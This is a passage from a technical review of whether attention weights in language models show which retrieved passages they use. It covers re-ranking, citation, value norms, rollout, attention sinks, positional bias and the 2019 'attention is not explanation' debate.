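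The method is fast and always returns a complete ranking because the model processes the documents once, then the two queries, and generates no text. Asking a model to write out the ranking is less dependable. Mistral 7B, one of the two models in the experiments, produced a correctly formatted list only 34.3% of the time.

The third step removes attention unrelated to the query by subtracting the attention each document receives when the query is "N/A". Every document is equally irrelevant to "N/A", so any differences in attention must come from the model's biases. Chen and colleagues found that documents at the beginning and end of the prompt received extra attention, as did titles, names and punctuation. Suppose the bus timetable comes last in the prompt and receives 0.30 of the attention with the real question and 0.28 with "N/A", while passage A receives 0.25 and 0.10. The timetable ranks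 first by raw weight, but after the subtraction passage A scores 0.15 and the timetable 0.02.

Calibration probably also reduces the advantage of long documents. Adding up token weights favours them even when the query is "N/A", so the subtraction should cancel part of the effect. Chen and colleagues argue that the method avoids this bias even without calibration, because each query token's weights sum to one, but that total covers the whole prompt, not each document.

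With Llama 3.1 8B, in-context re-ranking averaged 49.1 on eleven test collections. The original word-matching search averaged 40.1, and the same model averaged 48.6 when it wrote out its rankings. The gap between ranking by attention and written rankings was much larger on some collections. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, ranking by attention scored 84.5 and written rankings scored 66.7. On DBPedia, where many irrelevant documents share words with the query, ranking by attention scored 35.3 and written rankings scored 41.4.

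Raw weights did much worse. On two of the collections, the full method averaged 57.1. It averaged 50.0 without calibration, and 46.3 when it kept calibration but used only the last query token's attention. The best measure of relevance here is therefore the change in attention when the real query replaces an empty one, summed over the whole query, which a heat map of one forward pass does not show.

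### Word overlap and concentration

The DBPedia result suggests that some of the attention goes to matching words rather than matching meaning. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ReAttn*, adjust the calibrated scores to counter this. If a token from the query appears in $n$ of the $N$ candidate documents, they multiply its score by

$$w = \frac{\log\frac{N+1}{n+1}}{\log(N+1)} .$$

They re-ranked 200 documents at a time. A query word that appears in all 200 gets a multiplier of zero, a word in 20 of them gets 0.43, and a word in only one gets 0.87. In a search about a bridge, the word "bridge" would hardly count, because nearly every candidate contains it.

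A second adjustment lowers the scores of documents that get most of their score from a few tokens. Tian and colleagues measure how evenly each document's score is spread over its tokens, using entropy scaled from 0 to 1. They then multiply the score by one plus the document's entropy minus a weighted average of the entropy over all the documents. A document with an entropy of 0.6 loses a fifth of its score when the average is 0.8. It isn't obvious that this should help, since a single date can make a passage relevant.

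Together, the two adjustments slightly improved in-context re-ranking, raising its average score across eleven BEIR collections by 0.8 to 1.0 points for the three models. With the smallest model, each adjustment alone raised the average from 46.5 to 46.8, and both together raised it to 47.3. That model's largest gain was 2.1 points on DBPedia, which is consistent with shared words being the problem there.

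Choosing better heads can make more difference. In the same experiments, an earlier method, QRhead, which uses only heads that attended to relevant text in a labelled dataset, scored 48.6 with that model before any adjustment. Layers differ too. In *AttentionRetriever*, Fu, Do and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that take several steps to answer and checked how highly each layer's attention ranked the paragraph needed for each step. Only some layers, mostly in the second half of the network, ranked these paragraphs well. Earlier layers tended to favour the paragraph for the first step, while later layers tended to favour those for steps that depended on it. Averaging over all layers obscures this sequence, much as averaging over hops did for the memory network's milk question.

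Jin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Weights as an Indicator*, studied how attention weights vary with the aggregation method, the type of token, and the quality and position of the documents. They used the findings to rank, place and filter documents for RAG without further training, and reported better results than the baselines. They treated the model's estimate of a document's importance and its positional bias as separate problems. Hsieh (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, corrected positional bias in the attention itself, which also improved the generated answers.

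Because attention weights are relative, none of these methods shows whether even the best candidate is good. The attention sink, here the first token of the prompt, may help. In an experiment in *AttnComp* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B received questions with 20 documents from ranks 1–20, 41–60 or 81–100 of a search, or with 20 random Wikipedia documents. Attention to the first token increased as the documents became less relevant, but it stayed fairly stable across the three sets of search results. It therefore seems better at detecting random text than at distinguishing good results from mediocre ones.

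### Relevant passages that contradict the claim

FEVER includes the false claim that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*. In-context re-ranking gave first place to a passage that names the real director, George A. Romero. The word-matching search had ranked this passage 11th. When the model wrote out a ranking, it placed the passage 28th, behind one about a film Kieślowski did direct. The passage about Romero is highly relevant, and it refutes the claim.

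This was typical. On FEVER, attention beat the written rankings by 26 points for claims that the evidence contradicts and by 9 points for claims that it supports. The benchmark counts both kinds of evidence as relevant, so a high score doesn't mean that attention identifies support. If the model answered that Kieślowski directed the film and cited the passage with the most attention, that passage would contradict the answer.

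### Reading citations off the weights

To find support for an answer, researchers look at attention while the model writes the answer, not while it reads the question. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, used this attention to add citations to short spans of an answer. For each answer token, they averaged the attention over all heads in one layer just above the middle of the model and kept the two prompt tokens with the highest weights. They discarded isolated tokens from this selection, since lone punctuation marks often act as attention sinks. They then cited the passage that received the most attention from the whole span.

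This has a weakness because the model generates one word at a time. In "The company earned one million dollars in 2012", the model generates "one" before "million dollars" and "in 2012", so the attention at that point can't reflect those later words. Ding and colleagues used a grammatical parser to find the other words in the same statement, and added the attention from those words.

The citations were tested on two datasets, QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN, in which human annotators had marked the source of each span. With the model Qwen2 7B, attention alone identified the marked source 79.4% of the time on QuoteSum and 70.9% on VERI-GRAN. Adding the parser raised these figures to 93.3% and 84.6%. GPT-4 scored 90.6% and 62.1%. Most of the spans were close to verbatim quotations, which are easier to match to a source than paraphrases.

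*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous 2026 submission, describes a method that handles paraphrase and uses a single head. The head was chosen using a model's answers to 200 questions about long documents. A separate text encoder matched each clause of an answer with the source sentence closest in meaning. A head gained points when its highest weight fell in the matching sentence, and lost points for concentrating on one sentence when the clause had no good match.

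For each clause, the method then averages that head's attention over the clause's tokens and sums it within each source sentence. It rescales these totals to sum to one, which gives a distribution over the $M$ source sentences. To decide whether to cite, it subtracts the distribution's entropy, divided by $\log M$, from the largest share. If the result is above −0.7, it cites every sentence with more than half the largest share. Otherwise it gives no citation. With 100 source sentences and the remaining attention spread evenly, one sentence needs about a fifth of the total to be cited.

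Concentrated attention counts here as a reason to cite, whereas ReAttn treats it as a fault to correct. The first rule measures attention across sentences and the second measures it across the tokens of a single document, so both can be useful. But there is clearly no general rule that concentrated attention is more trustworthy.

On the benchmark LongBench-Cite, citations drawn from the attention of four models had F1 scores between 82.7 and 86.4. The score combines whether the cited text supports each statement and whether each citation is relevant. Citations that GPT-4o wrote when prompted scored 65.6, and those found by matching answer clauses to sources by meaning scored at most 68.2. LongCite-8B, a model trained to write citations, scored 72.0 with the citations it wrote and 86.4 with those drawn from its attention. Adding more attention heads made the results slightly worse.

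For all these scores, GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement. Human annotators made comparable judgements for QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN. These labels measure support, which is what someone checking an answer usually needs. The submission also calls its citations a trace of the evidence the model used. The benchmark can't test that claim, and the submission's method for selecting the head doesn't test it either, because it rewards heads for pointing to text that resembles the answer.

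### Finding a passage and using it

Attention weights can reliably identify the relevant passage without showing that the model used it. In-context re-ranking is the clearest example. It takes its weights while the model reads the question, before the model writes anything, so the ranking would be the same even if the model then ignored every document.

The FEVER scores suggest that a model's output sometimes doesn't fully reflect the information in its attention weights. Rankings of the evidence based on Llama 3.1 8B's attention were far better than the rankings the model wrote. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two methods used different prompts and the written rankings covered 20 documents at a time.

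Language models often answer less accurately when the evidence is in the middle of a long input. Fu and colleagues hid a sentence in documents of about 100,000 tokens and counted the attention heads whose highest weight fell on it. The count didn't drop when the sentence was in the middle. This is compatible with the positional bias that Chen and colleagues found, because they averaged over all heads, and a few heads can reliably give the sentence their highest weight even when the average favours the ends. If a few heads do this, a wrong answer about the middle of a document doesn't always mean that the model failed to locate the evidence.

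Correct answers can be just as misleading, because a model can attend to passages that didn't supply the answer. In the failed training run that Li and colleagues describe, the reader answered 27% of the questions correctly, although only 3% had an answer in the retrieved passages. For at least 24% of the questions, the reader attended to the passages but must have got the correct answer from somewhere else, most likely the model's parameters.

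Citations have the same problem. If a model answers "1932" from memory and a citation tool links the answer to passage A, a human annotator and GPT-4o would both accept the citation. It would pass every test of relevance and support, even if removing A left the answer unchanged.

Ding and colleagues ran a removal test of this kind, deleting the cited passage and measuring how far the log probability of the answer span fell. The table gives their results when Qwen2 both wrote the answers and supplied the citations. The rival method compares the model's internal states at the answer with those at the source text, without using attention weights.

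| Method | QuoteSum: agrees with annotators | QuoteSum: fall after removal | VERI-GRAN: agrees with annotators | VERI-GRAN: fall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 79.4% | 4.08 | 70.9% | 2.39 |
| Similarity of internal states | 80.4% | 5.85 | 67.1% | 3.47 |
| Attention with parser | 93.3% | 6.17 | 84.6% | 3.48 |
| Random passage | not given | 0.81 | not given | 0.13 |
| Most influential passage | not given | 6.41 | not given | 4.03 |

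On VERI-GRAN, attention alone agreed with the annotators more often than the rival method did, yet the passages it chose mattered less to the model. Agreement with human labels is therefore a poor guide to which method better tracks influence. (The two tests used different answers, existing ones for the labels and newly generated ones for the removals, so some of the difference may come from that.)

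With the parser, attention did well on both tests, and on QuoteSum it came close to the best possible choice of passage. This is some evidence that attention can find influential passages, but Ding and colleagues had restricted the removal test to spans that already appeared to depend on the documents. For such spans, the passage that supports the answer will usually be the one that influenced it, so a method that detects support well will also appear to detect influence well. The test largely excluded answers from memory, where a passage can support the answer without having influenced it.

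Another of their results fits this reading. When Llama 2 supplied the attention weights for answers that Qwen2 had written, the fall on QuoteSum was 6.18, almost the same as the 6.17 with Qwen2's own weights. Llama 2 didn't write those answers, so its weights can't record how Qwen2 produced them. They reflect how well the passages match the answer, which any competent model can work out from the texts. Ding and colleagues also suggest using the method on answers that people wrote, where the weights can't show what the writer relied on.

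A record can also be the source of an answer without supporting it. Suppose the model mistakenly uses B, the record that construction began in 1928, to answer that the bridge opened in 1928. Citing B would accurately identify where the answer came from, but a judge of support would mark the citation as wrong.

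## Why a large weight can carry little information

A candidate's contribution is its weight times its value vector, so a passage can receive most of a head's attention and still add very little if its value vector is small. A heat map of attention doesn't show this because it leaves out the value vector.

### Weight times value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head as

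$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O .$$

Here $x_j$ is the model's current vector for token $j$. The function $f$ computes the token's value vector and then applies the linear transformation that follows the head. They measured the token's contribution by the length $\|\alpha_j f(x_j)\|$, which is the weight times the length of the transformed value vector.

In the bridge example, suppose the transformed value vectors of A, B and C have lengths 0.2, 2 and 1. Suppose also that one direction in the model's internal state favours the answer "1932" over "1928". The last two columns of the table also take direction into account, and give the cosine of the angle between each contribution and the direction that favours "1932".

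| Candidate | Weight | Value length | Contribution | Cosine | Push towards "1932" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (opened in 1932) | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.9 | +0.120 |
| B (construction began in 1928) | 0.245 | 2 | 0.489 | −0.5 | −0.245 |
| C (bus timetable) | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |

A has nearly three times the weight of B, but B's contribution is more than three times as long as A's. B's contribution also opposes A's and favours the wrong year, so the head as a whole favours the wrong year. Anyone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the head was mostly using A.

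In practice, value vectors usually don't differ this much in length. Kobayashi and colleagues measured them in BERT, an early Google transformer that encodes text instead of writing it, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. On average, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head was 22% of their mean, but in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The big mismatches were concentrated on a few kinds of token. BERT's input format puts a separator token after each paragraph, and many heads give it a lot of weight. Its value vectors tend to be shortest where its weight is largest (the rank correlation was −0.69), so it usually contributes little. The same pattern was weaker for full stops and commas (−0.25) and almost absent for ordinary words (−0.06).

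Rarer words had longer value vectors. The rank correlation between vector length and word frequency rank (with 1 as the most common word) was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for attention weights. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words through their value vectors, an effect that is not visible in the attention weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues then checked whether contributions match human judgements better than weights do. They trained a German-to-English translator and used its attention to work out which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with contributions. A standard word-alignment program had an error rate of 28.4, and a better one had 21.0. *Atlas* used the same product of weight and value length to rank passages.

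The choice of time step made a bigger difference than the choice of measure. Those error rates came from pairing each German word with the English word the decoder had just read. Pairing it with the English word the decoder was about to write gave best error rates of 47.7 and 41.4. Early layers mostly attended to the source of the previous word, and later layers to the source of the next one. Matching a weight to the wrong answer token can therefore be more misleading than ignoring value vectors.

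Length has its own limitation, as the last column of the table shows. Lengths also can't be added up across heads, because one head's contribution from a token can cancel another's. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add the vectors from all the heads in a layer, then measure the length of the sum.

### What a position holds after several layers

Every layer after the first attends to vectors that earlier layers have mixed. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much mixing occurs in BERT by calculating how sensitive each internal vector is to each input token. The token at a vector's own position contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and last.

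In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions. Yet a linear transformation of the final vectors recovered the original token 93% of the time. The vector at a position therefore usually keeps a recognisable trace of its original token, though most of its content comes from elsewhere.

This matters less for whole passages than for single words, because nearby tokens contributed the most and usually belong to the same passage. But the inputs in this experiment had at most 92 tokens, and distant tokens contributed more in the later layers. When a prompt contains several passages, a good deal of information may move between them.

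In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout, a three-step method for tracing attention back to the input.

1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer $l$ to get a matrix $W_l$, in which each row holds the weights that one position gives to all the others.
2. Mix this equally with the identity matrix, $A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$. The identity matrix stands for the residual connection, through which each position also carries its own vector forward unchanged.
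3. Multiply the matrices, $R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$. Each entry of $R$ adds up all the paths from an input token to a final position, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose a two-layer model has one position each for passage A, passage B and the question. In the first layer, B attends to A with weight 0.9 and to itself with weight 0.1, while A and the question attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the question attends to B with weight 0.7, to A with 0.1 and to itself with 0.2. B's raw weight in the second layer is therefore seven times A's. Rollout gives A a direct share of 0.05 plus an indirect share of 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.1575 through B, for a total of 0.2075. B's share is slightly smaller, at 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.1925, because much of the information at B's position had come from A.

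A variant that Abnar and Zuidema call attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from a final position to each input token.

They tested both on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention at the position the model uses for its prediction. The table gives the average rank correlations.

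| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Tracing the weights back to the input made a big difference for the last layer, which people often plot. Raw attention in the first layer, where the tokens haven't been mixed yet, did about as well as rollout over the whole network.

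The improvement doesn't carry over to every model. On a sentiment classifier, Abnar and Zuidema found that the last layer's correlations with the gradients of the output were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all too weak to be much use.

Rollout leaves out value vectors and everything that happens between the attention layers, and it assumes that the residual connection always carries exactly half of the signal. The 2026 paper *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* rightly treats the result as propagation under the rollout approximation, not as how the model's internal vectors actually change.

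Language models that write text pose another problem because each token can attend only to earlier ones. The first tokens of the prompt therefore collect weight from every later position, and multiplying the layers together compounds this. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would need a correction for such models. The tests in *AtMan* (2023) support this warning. An adapted version of rollout, used to find the relevant text in a question-answering dataset, reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which alters the attention and measures the effect on the output. Most systems that answer from retrieved passages use models of this kind, so plain rollout is a poor choice for them.

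### Different weights, same output

Even within one head, different weights can produce the same output. Suppose the value vectors of A, B and C have one entry each, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The usual weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 produce an output of 1.425, and so do weights of 0.765, 0.045 and 0.190. B has lost about four fifths of its weight and fallen behind C, but this doesn't affect later parts of the model because they receive only the head's output.

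Brunner and colleagues proved that this is possible whenever the input is long enough. Suppose the head attends to $n$ tokens and each value vector has $d$ entries. A change $\tilde\alpha$ to the weights leaves the output alone, and keeps the total at one, if

$$\sum_i \tilde\alpha_i v_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \tilde\alpha_i = 0 .$$

These are $d+1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, so whenever $n > d+1$ there are infinitely many solutions. The new weights must also stay positive, and they do if the changes are small enough, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so 66 tokens are enough for infinitely many solutions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would leave at least 935 independent ways to shift the weights in such a head without affecting its output.

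Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output by subtracting the weights' projection onto the set of changes that leave the output the same. They call what remains effective attention. In BERT, it matched raw attention for inputs of up to 64 tokens, but the match got worse as inputs grew towards 128 tokens. The large weights on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from the value vectors. Effective weights can be negative, and they don't have to sum to one because the projection ignores that requirement. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a version that does sum to one and still gives the same output.

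This proof shows only that the weights can't be recovered from the output. The model still computed one particular set of weights, and anyone with access to its internals can print them. The alternative weights may also be ones that the model could never have produced. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts alternative weights only if the head could obtain them from its own computations.

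The proof undermines fine comparisons between weights. If a head spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens, moderate differences between their weights may have no effect. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token leaves much less room for alternative weights, because the other weights can hardly fall any further.

### Weight with nowhere else to go

Softmax attention weights always sum to one, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with the explanation that early tokens make good sinks because every later token can attend to them.

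*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this in an experiment on one-layer, single-head models whose task was to respond only at a trigger token. With softmax, the head put almost all its weight on the first token at every position without the trigger. With ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to a fixed total, accuracy was about the same and the sink did not form. The sum-to-one rule seems to cause the sink, at least in a model this small.

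In large models, sinks form even in sequences of random tokens. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) follows the first token through Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. The token's attention weight is low at first, then jumps at around the second layer, at the same point as the length of its internal vector. The paper treats the long vector as the trigger, although the timing alone can't establish that.

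What does a sink do to the passages? Its value vector is close to zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes, so the output of a head with a sink is approximately

$$z \approx (1-\alpha_{\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde\alpha_j v_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_{\text{sink}}} .$$

The sink therefore controls how much the whole head contributes. If it takes 0.9 of the weight in the bridge example, A, B and C are left with 0.067, 0.024 and 0.009, and each contributes a tenth of what it did before. Researchers sometimes drop the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to one. Here that would give 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 again, and hide that the head was almost switched off.

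A sink can affect a model's performance even though it adds almost nothing to the model's internal state. *Sink-Aware Pruning* reports that removing sinks can severely hurt models that write from left to right. Presumably the weight then shifts to tokens that do have something to add. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, sinks move from step to step, and masking the main ones causes only minor losses.

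In the *AttnComp* experiment, the sink's weight rose clearly only when the documents were random. Irrelevant documents still received a fair amount of attention even when the prompt contained nothing better.

AttnComp got a more useful signal by training 16 heads from layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B to attend to the relevant documents, or to the instruction at the start of the prompt if no document was relevant. The instruction then worked something like Yang and Mitchell's sentinel, an entry that means "none of these". The confidence score was one minus the instruction's share of the attention. On HotpotQA, answers with a score below 0.1 had an average F1 of 0.13, and those above 0.9 averaged 0.91. Across all the questions, the correlation between confidence and F1 was a modest 0.35.

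### Weight that follows position

Weights can also mislead because of positional bias, which in-context re-ranking has to correct. Research on this bias grew out of *Lost in the Middle* (2024), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that language models recall information from the middle of their input less well.

In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the attention weights. They measured the average attention from the question to each document in ten models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. The first and last documents got more attention than those in between. When they removed the punctuation, capital letters and document labels, so that the documents ran together, the pattern disappeared. The extra weight seems to go to the first and last documents in what the model recognises as a list, not to the start and end of the text itself.

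Next they gave the models HotpotQA questions with two relevant documents and one irrelevant one, in all six possible orders. The models were more accurate with orders in which the relevant documents got the most attention. Yi and colleagues turned this into a method: they measure once how much attention a model gives to each place in the list, then put the best-matching documents in the places that get the most. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy from 45.0%, with the documents in order of relevance, to 46.3%, but for InternLM3 8B, accuracy dropped from 42.9% to 41.6%.

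Moving a document changes both its position and its attention weight, and position could affect the answer in other ways, so none of this isolates attention as the cause.

Instead of moving the documents, one can correct the weights, as Hsieh's *Found in the Middle* and in-context re-ranking do. Such corrections assume that attention has a positional part that can be separated from the rest. Yi and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly, writing the expected attention at position $p$ in layer $l$ as

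$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_p^{(l)}\big] = f(p) + \epsilon_p^{(l)},$$

where $f(p)$ depends only on position and $\epsilon_p^{(l)}$ on content. They argue that position dominates in the early layers and content in the later ones. In line with this, reordering worked best with attention from the earliest layers. If they are right, an average over all layers gives documents at the edges an advantage that has little to do with what they contain.

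*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) measured influence instead of attention and found no such advantage. It used Shapley values. A document's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that document is added to many different combinations of the others. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, each given ten documents that averaged 50 to 90 words.

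When the documents were in order of relevance, the early ones had more influence. This could have been a bias toward early positions or a response to relevance, since the prompt included this ranking. After Randl and colleagues shuffled the documents, influence was spread evenly over the positions.

They also placed the five best documents before or after five random ones. For Llama on one dataset, the rank correlation between a document's influence and how early it came was 0.50 with the best documents first and −0.26 with them last. The good documents therefore mostly kept their greater influence when they were moved to the end of the prompt. The second correlation is smaller in size, so coming early may also add some influence. But the best of the five came first within its group both times, which would explain at least part of the difference.

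These results don't contradict Yi and colleagues. A document at the edge can receive extra weight without having extra influence, for example if the weight falls on labels and punctuation that contribute little. No one has tested that explanation directly on these prompts. Both sets of experiments also used short inputs. Yi and colleagues' accuracy tests used three or five documents, and Randl and colleagues suggest that their own prompts were short enough for the models to take in completely. Evenly spread influence over a few hundred words is weak evidence about prompts of 100,000 tokens.

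### Learning how much to pass on

If weight and usefulness differ, a model could learn to correct for the difference. In *Warranted Attention*, Yu and Ha first measured how large the difference is. They trained a version of Fusion-in-Decoder to pick out the passage that supports the answer to a HotpotQA question. For each of 384 test examples, they took the five passages with the most attention and removed their contributions in every combination, keeping the other weights unchanged. They then computed Shapley values for the effect on the probability of the right passage.

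In 54.2% of the examples, the contribution from the passage with the most attention made the right choice less likely on average. Across all five passages, the figure was 49.9%. The rank correlation between attention and usefulness was −0.08. For this model, a large weight was practically no guide to whether a contribution helped. Yu and Ha had trained it only briefly, on at most 10,000 examples, so a stronger model might do better.

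Their remedy, Warrant, multiplies each contribution by a learned gate $g_j$ before adding them up:

$$h = \sum_j g_j\,\alpha_j v_j, \qquad 0.05 \le g_j \le 1 .$$

The gate depends on both the query and the candidate. The products $g_j\alpha_j$ don't have to sum to one, so the model can reduce one candidate's contribution without increasing the others, or reduce them all at once.

The main test used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which had to pick the supporting sentences from up to eight candidates. Without gates, the supporting sentences received less attention on average (0.0129) than distractors chosen to be difficult (0.0136) or random distractors (0.0194). With gates, the model passed on 0.89 of the contribution from supporting sentences, 0.51 from difficult distractors and 0.47 from random ones. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives 0.0115, 0.0069 and 0.0091, which puts the supporting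 sentences first. (This is only a rough calculation, because the weights and the gates come from two separately trained models.)

So the gates learned the distinction that the weights did not capture. The training task, identifying the supporting sentences, helped them do so, but the final ranking barely improved. Yu and Ha scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting sentence always comes first. Over five training runs, gating raised it from 0.9111 to 0.9141, and the gated model scored higher in four of the runs. The share of wrongly selected sentences fell from 22.7% to 22.2%.

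Results with other models were no better. Fusion-in-Decoder scored 0.6565 without gates and 0.6574 with them, while a model designed for long documents fell from 0.6701 to 0.6670. All these tests measured evidence selection, so they don't show whether gates improve answers. On Fusion-in-Decoder, Yu and Ha also tried four alternatives, including a single gate for all the passages and gates that ignore the question. All four scored slightly higher than the full method, and the best, at 0.6593, rescaled the gated weights to sum to one again.

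## The dispute over attention as explanation

Most of the measurements in the last section came after a dispute that began in 2019. Many papers had printed heat maps of attention weights and presented them as the reasons for a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, objected to the practice, although Wallace had earlier co-written a paper of that kind. Their argument goes like this:

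1. **Agreement.** If attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the inputs in roughly the same order as other sound measures of importance.
2. **Uniqueness.** If very different weights would have produced the same prediction, the actual weights don't explain it.
3. **Failure.** In the models they examined, attention weights mostly fail both tests.

They concluded that attention weights don't explain those models' predictions. Failing either test would be enough to support that conclusion, so a full defence of attention has to address both.

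The argument is about faithful explanation, an account that matches how the model reached its output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. To show how much the two can differ, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system whose heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the predictions that came with sensible-looking maps, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with those predictions.

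### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace mainly tested a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention head averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For comparison, they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news stories by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital records and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

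They also tested question answering on news articles and on bAbI, the collection of short invented stories that the early memory networks used. Answering a bAbI question requires one, two or three of the facts stated in the story. The models tested here give a weight to each word, whereas the memory networks gave one to each fact.

They compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient shows how much the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input vector, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the output from deleting the word. They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which depends on how many pairs of words both measures put in the same order. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order and 0 if half are, so a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the measures agree on the order of about 68% of pairs.

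| Task | Recurrent encoder: gradient | Recurrent encoder: leave-one-out | Simple encoder: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Questions about news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

For the two-fact questions, attention and leave-one-out put only about 56% of the pairs in the same order, barely better than chance. The recurrent model answered just 48% of those questions correctly, but the weak agreement still counts against attention as an explanation, because a faithful explanation has to cover wrong answers too.

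The simple encoder's weights agreed with the gradients much better, but it was much worse at answering the questions. Jain and Wallace attribute the low agreement to the recurrent encoder, which, like BERT's layers, mixes information between words before attention weighs them.

One could object that most words in a long text hardly matter, so their ranking is mostly noise, which lowers $\tau$. Jain and Wallace reply that noise should equally lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on average those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2. They concede that attention might agree well with the other two measures on the few most important words. This concession is significant for retrieved knowledge because someone looking at ten passages usually wants to know which one or two mattered.

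### Substituting other weights

To test whether different attention weights would produce similar outputs, Jain and Wallace kept each trained model and its word vectors but replaced the weights. First they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and took the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word originally had a large weight. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to the word "waste", but shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The clearest exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where shuffling changed the prediction considerably because a few words almost determine the diagnosis.

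Next they searched, separately for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search solves

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon .$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are. It runs from 0, for identical weights, to about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of output probabilities. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum distance. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without noticeably changing the prediction.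 Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

One of their bAbI examples is a two-sentence story: "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden." The question is where Sandra is. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), the model originally attended to "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, and when the search shifted the attention to "garden" in the sentence about John, the output changed by only 0.003.

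As explanations, these are completely different, since John's whereabouts don't support an answer about Sandra. But both sentences supply the word "garden", which is the answer, so it isn't surprising that the output stayed the same. The vector for John's "garden" may also have contained something about Sandra, because the encoder reads in both directions. A more telling test would put John in the kitchen, so that attending to the wrong fact would supply the wrong word. (Other researchers have since altered the facts in knowledge graphs to see whether their content matters.)

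### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ignored everything the encoder does and tested a narrower claim, that the weights show which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter to the model's decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed.

Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. The main classifier has two attention layers, one over the words of each sentence and one over the sentences. They tested only the sentence-level layer, which typically covers ten or fewer sentences, roughly the number of passages in a RAG prompt.

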